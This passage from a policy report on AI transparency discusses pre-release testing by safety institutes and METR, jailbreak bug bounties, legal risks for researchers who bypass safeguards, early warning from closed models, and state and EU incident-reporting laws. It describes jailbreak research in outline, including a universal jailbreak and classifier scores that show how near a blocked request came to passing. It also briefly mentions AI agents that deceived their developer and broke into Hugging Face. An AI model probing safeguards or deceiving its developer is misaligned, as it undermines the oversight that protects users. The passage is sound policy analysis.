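Government institutes get some of the deepest access. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute now called CAISI test their major models before and after release, and the British institute, AISI, has also tested models early. In 2025 Anthropic gave both institutes versions of Claude with different levels of protection and showed them how its classifiers scored their requests. Testers can find weaknesses faster with these scores because they learn how close a blocked request came to getting through, which an ordinary attacker can't see.

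The public learns only part of what the institutes find. AISI publishes how long its experts need to jailbreak models but does not name the models. Withholding the names avoids telling criminals which model to attack, but it also keeps customers from choosing the best-defended provider.

Developers also bring in private testers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, examined GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the model on the condition that OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the report before publication. The information helped METR make a better-informed judgement, but readers had to trust that OpenAI had not removed anything important. Five of the 13 companies in the index named the outside organisations they had hired to assess risks; Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not.

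Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, attract many more testers. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude that had new filters. The 339 participants spent an estimated total of 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic published these results, but OpenAI required participants in its 2025 bounties for biology jailbreaks to keep their findings confidential.

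Other researchers use ordinary accounts. Wan and colleagues found that five companies disclosed programs that give outside researchers free use of their models. Outside researchers may not be able to use the models that worry defenders most, because OpenAI and Anthropic limit those to vetted users. Restricting access keeps some attackers out, but it also leaves fewer people able to check what the company says about the model.

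### Researchers who break the rules

A researcher looking for jailbreaks behaves much like an attacker, and most providers' terms forbid users from bypassing safeguards. The provider may close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Someone who depends on their account for paid work has a strong reason not to investigate.

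In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to close their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. A university or other independent body could decide which researchers qualify, so that companies don't choose who examines their models.

Attackers might pose as researchers, just as the spies who used Claude posed as security testers. Advance registration would solve much of this problem, because the provider would know who was running the tests and could still act against anyone who misused the results. But registration would not suit researchers who want to find out how the company treats someone it does not recognise.

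American law gives outside testers limited help. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of testing, mainly because the obstacles came from companies' control of their own services. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, whether by suing them or cutting off their access.

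### What an interface hides

Even a researcher with full permission cannot rule out rare failures by sending messages to a model. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, criminals who sent 100,000 similar requests would get about 300 answers.

The tester also cannot always tell what produced a result. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter. A weak answer may come from a weaker model that took over the request or from hidden limits like those on Fable 5. The provider can change the model between two tests, or fix only the exact weaknesses it sees a researcher using and leave similar ones in place.

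A researcher who has a model's weights can retrain it to find out what it is capable of and can examine its internal workings. A closed developer could offer much of this without releasing the weights, by letting selected researchers use an unfiltered version on its own servers. Anthropic did something similar for the government institutes. A company's choices about disclosure, as well as its decision to keep the weights, therefore limit what most outsiders can learn.

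### Closed models as early warning

Closed models can show defenders what open models will soon be able to do. A 2024 report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, suggests treating the measured abilities of leading closed models as a "leading indicator", because open models are likely to match them within months or years. Organisations that commented on the report estimated the delay at roughly six months to a year and a half.

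The delay is now shorter. Mozilla estimates it at about 4.4 months for long tasks, and AISI estimates 4 to 7 months for cybersecurity. For this purpose, it makes sense to test closed models with their safeguards off, since criminals will be able to remove the safeguards from the open model that follows.

How much warning defenders get depends on when the developer publishes. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August.

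| When the company publishes what the model can do | Warning before the open model arrives |
|---|---|
| January, when it finishes the model | 7 months |
| April, when it releases the model | 4 months |
| June, after further testing | 2 months |
| Never | None, unless outsiders discover the ability themselves |

If the hospital needs six months to replace its equipment, only the January announcement comes early enough. A system card published on release day would be two months late, however thorough it was.

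The events of 2026 give a rough test of the method. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April, and GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on one important test in August. Someone who had read Anthropic's results and assumed the 6-to-10-month delay typical of most of 2025 would have expected a comparable model between October and February 2027. That forecast would have been right about what was coming but at least two months too late. Defenders should probably plan for a shorter delay than the last one measured.

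If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, many defenders might first have learned of these abilities from GLM-5.3. Rival developers also learn from published results what is possible, but most of them were probably pursuing the same abilities already.

### What the law requires

Until recently, developers decided for themselves what to disclose. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. Three American states have since required the largest developers to make such disclosures. The European Union imposes its own legal duties, which developers can meet by following a voluntary code of practice.

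| Rules | Start | Deadline for reporting incidents | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
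| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | Much the same, with the yearly summary from 2028 | Much the same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | Much the same, plus redacted audit reports | Incident reports, risk summaries and audit reports |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with penalties under the AI Act from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to reduce serious risks | Full model reports and incident reports |

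The American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A company can meet the requirement for a report on each new model by publishing a system card. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the state's bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures, so a developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks but can choose the method. However, if a developer doesn't follow the framework it has published, the state can fine it up to $1 million for each failure.

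The rules on internal-only models are mainly useful for early warning. Large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so officials may learn of a danger before a model is released. Officials can also pass incident reports to other agencies. But the state keeps the summaries confidential, and the hospital has no right to see them or the incident reports.

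The American laws would require developers to report few of the incidents described so far. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A developer must report harm resulting from such a risk, a loss of control or theft of weights that causes death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions.

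Grok's sexualised images and the break-ins by the French-speaking political hacker fall well outside these categories. The attack on Hugging Face probably does too, because it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. A regulator could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but deception counts under the law only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, though defenders would badly want to know about it. The European code does require developers to report serious security breaches, such as stolen weights, within five days.

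Shorter reporting deadlines help only after a company knows what has happened. New York's 72-hour deadline starts running when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face break-in to connect it with its own agents, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have brought an earlier report.

Unlike the other two states' laws, the Illinois law requires independent safety audits of frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to do so. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly Allen Advances Critical AI Safety Measure to Address Catastrophic Risks* explains that the auditors assess whether the developer has complied with the law. They could catch a company breaking its own promises, but they might have to pass a company that kept them, even if it had promised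 little.

European law also has developers give most information to officials rather than the public. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires developers to publish little beyond a summary of their training data. By late 2025, seven of the companies they scored, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed all of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, but they must still comply with the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

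### Why companies keep information back

Security is the reason for withholding information that is most directly relevant to misuse. A list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and published test questions might end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil the test. The American laws let developers redact published documents to protect security or trade secrets. Developers must normally explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

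Companies sometimes use security to justify more secrecy than it requires. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for not disclosing some information to the index, yet both described how they protect their weights from theft. In all, eight of the 13 companies described these protections, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

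Other reasons have more to do with money. Developers face copyright suits over their training data, and they may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Publishing evidence of a risk could also help an injured person sue. One company told the index's researchers that this kind of transparency did not suit businesses that sell to other businesses. But the index's three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand such information before they buy.

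Much of what the hospital needs is less sensitive than training data or working jailbreaks. It could plan better if it knew roughly how capable the newest internal models were and how often safeguards had nearly failed. Aviation shares information about near-accidents through NASA, which collects confidential reports from American pilots and others, removes identifying details, and publishes the results. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI because so few companies train the most capable models that readers could often guess which one had made a report.
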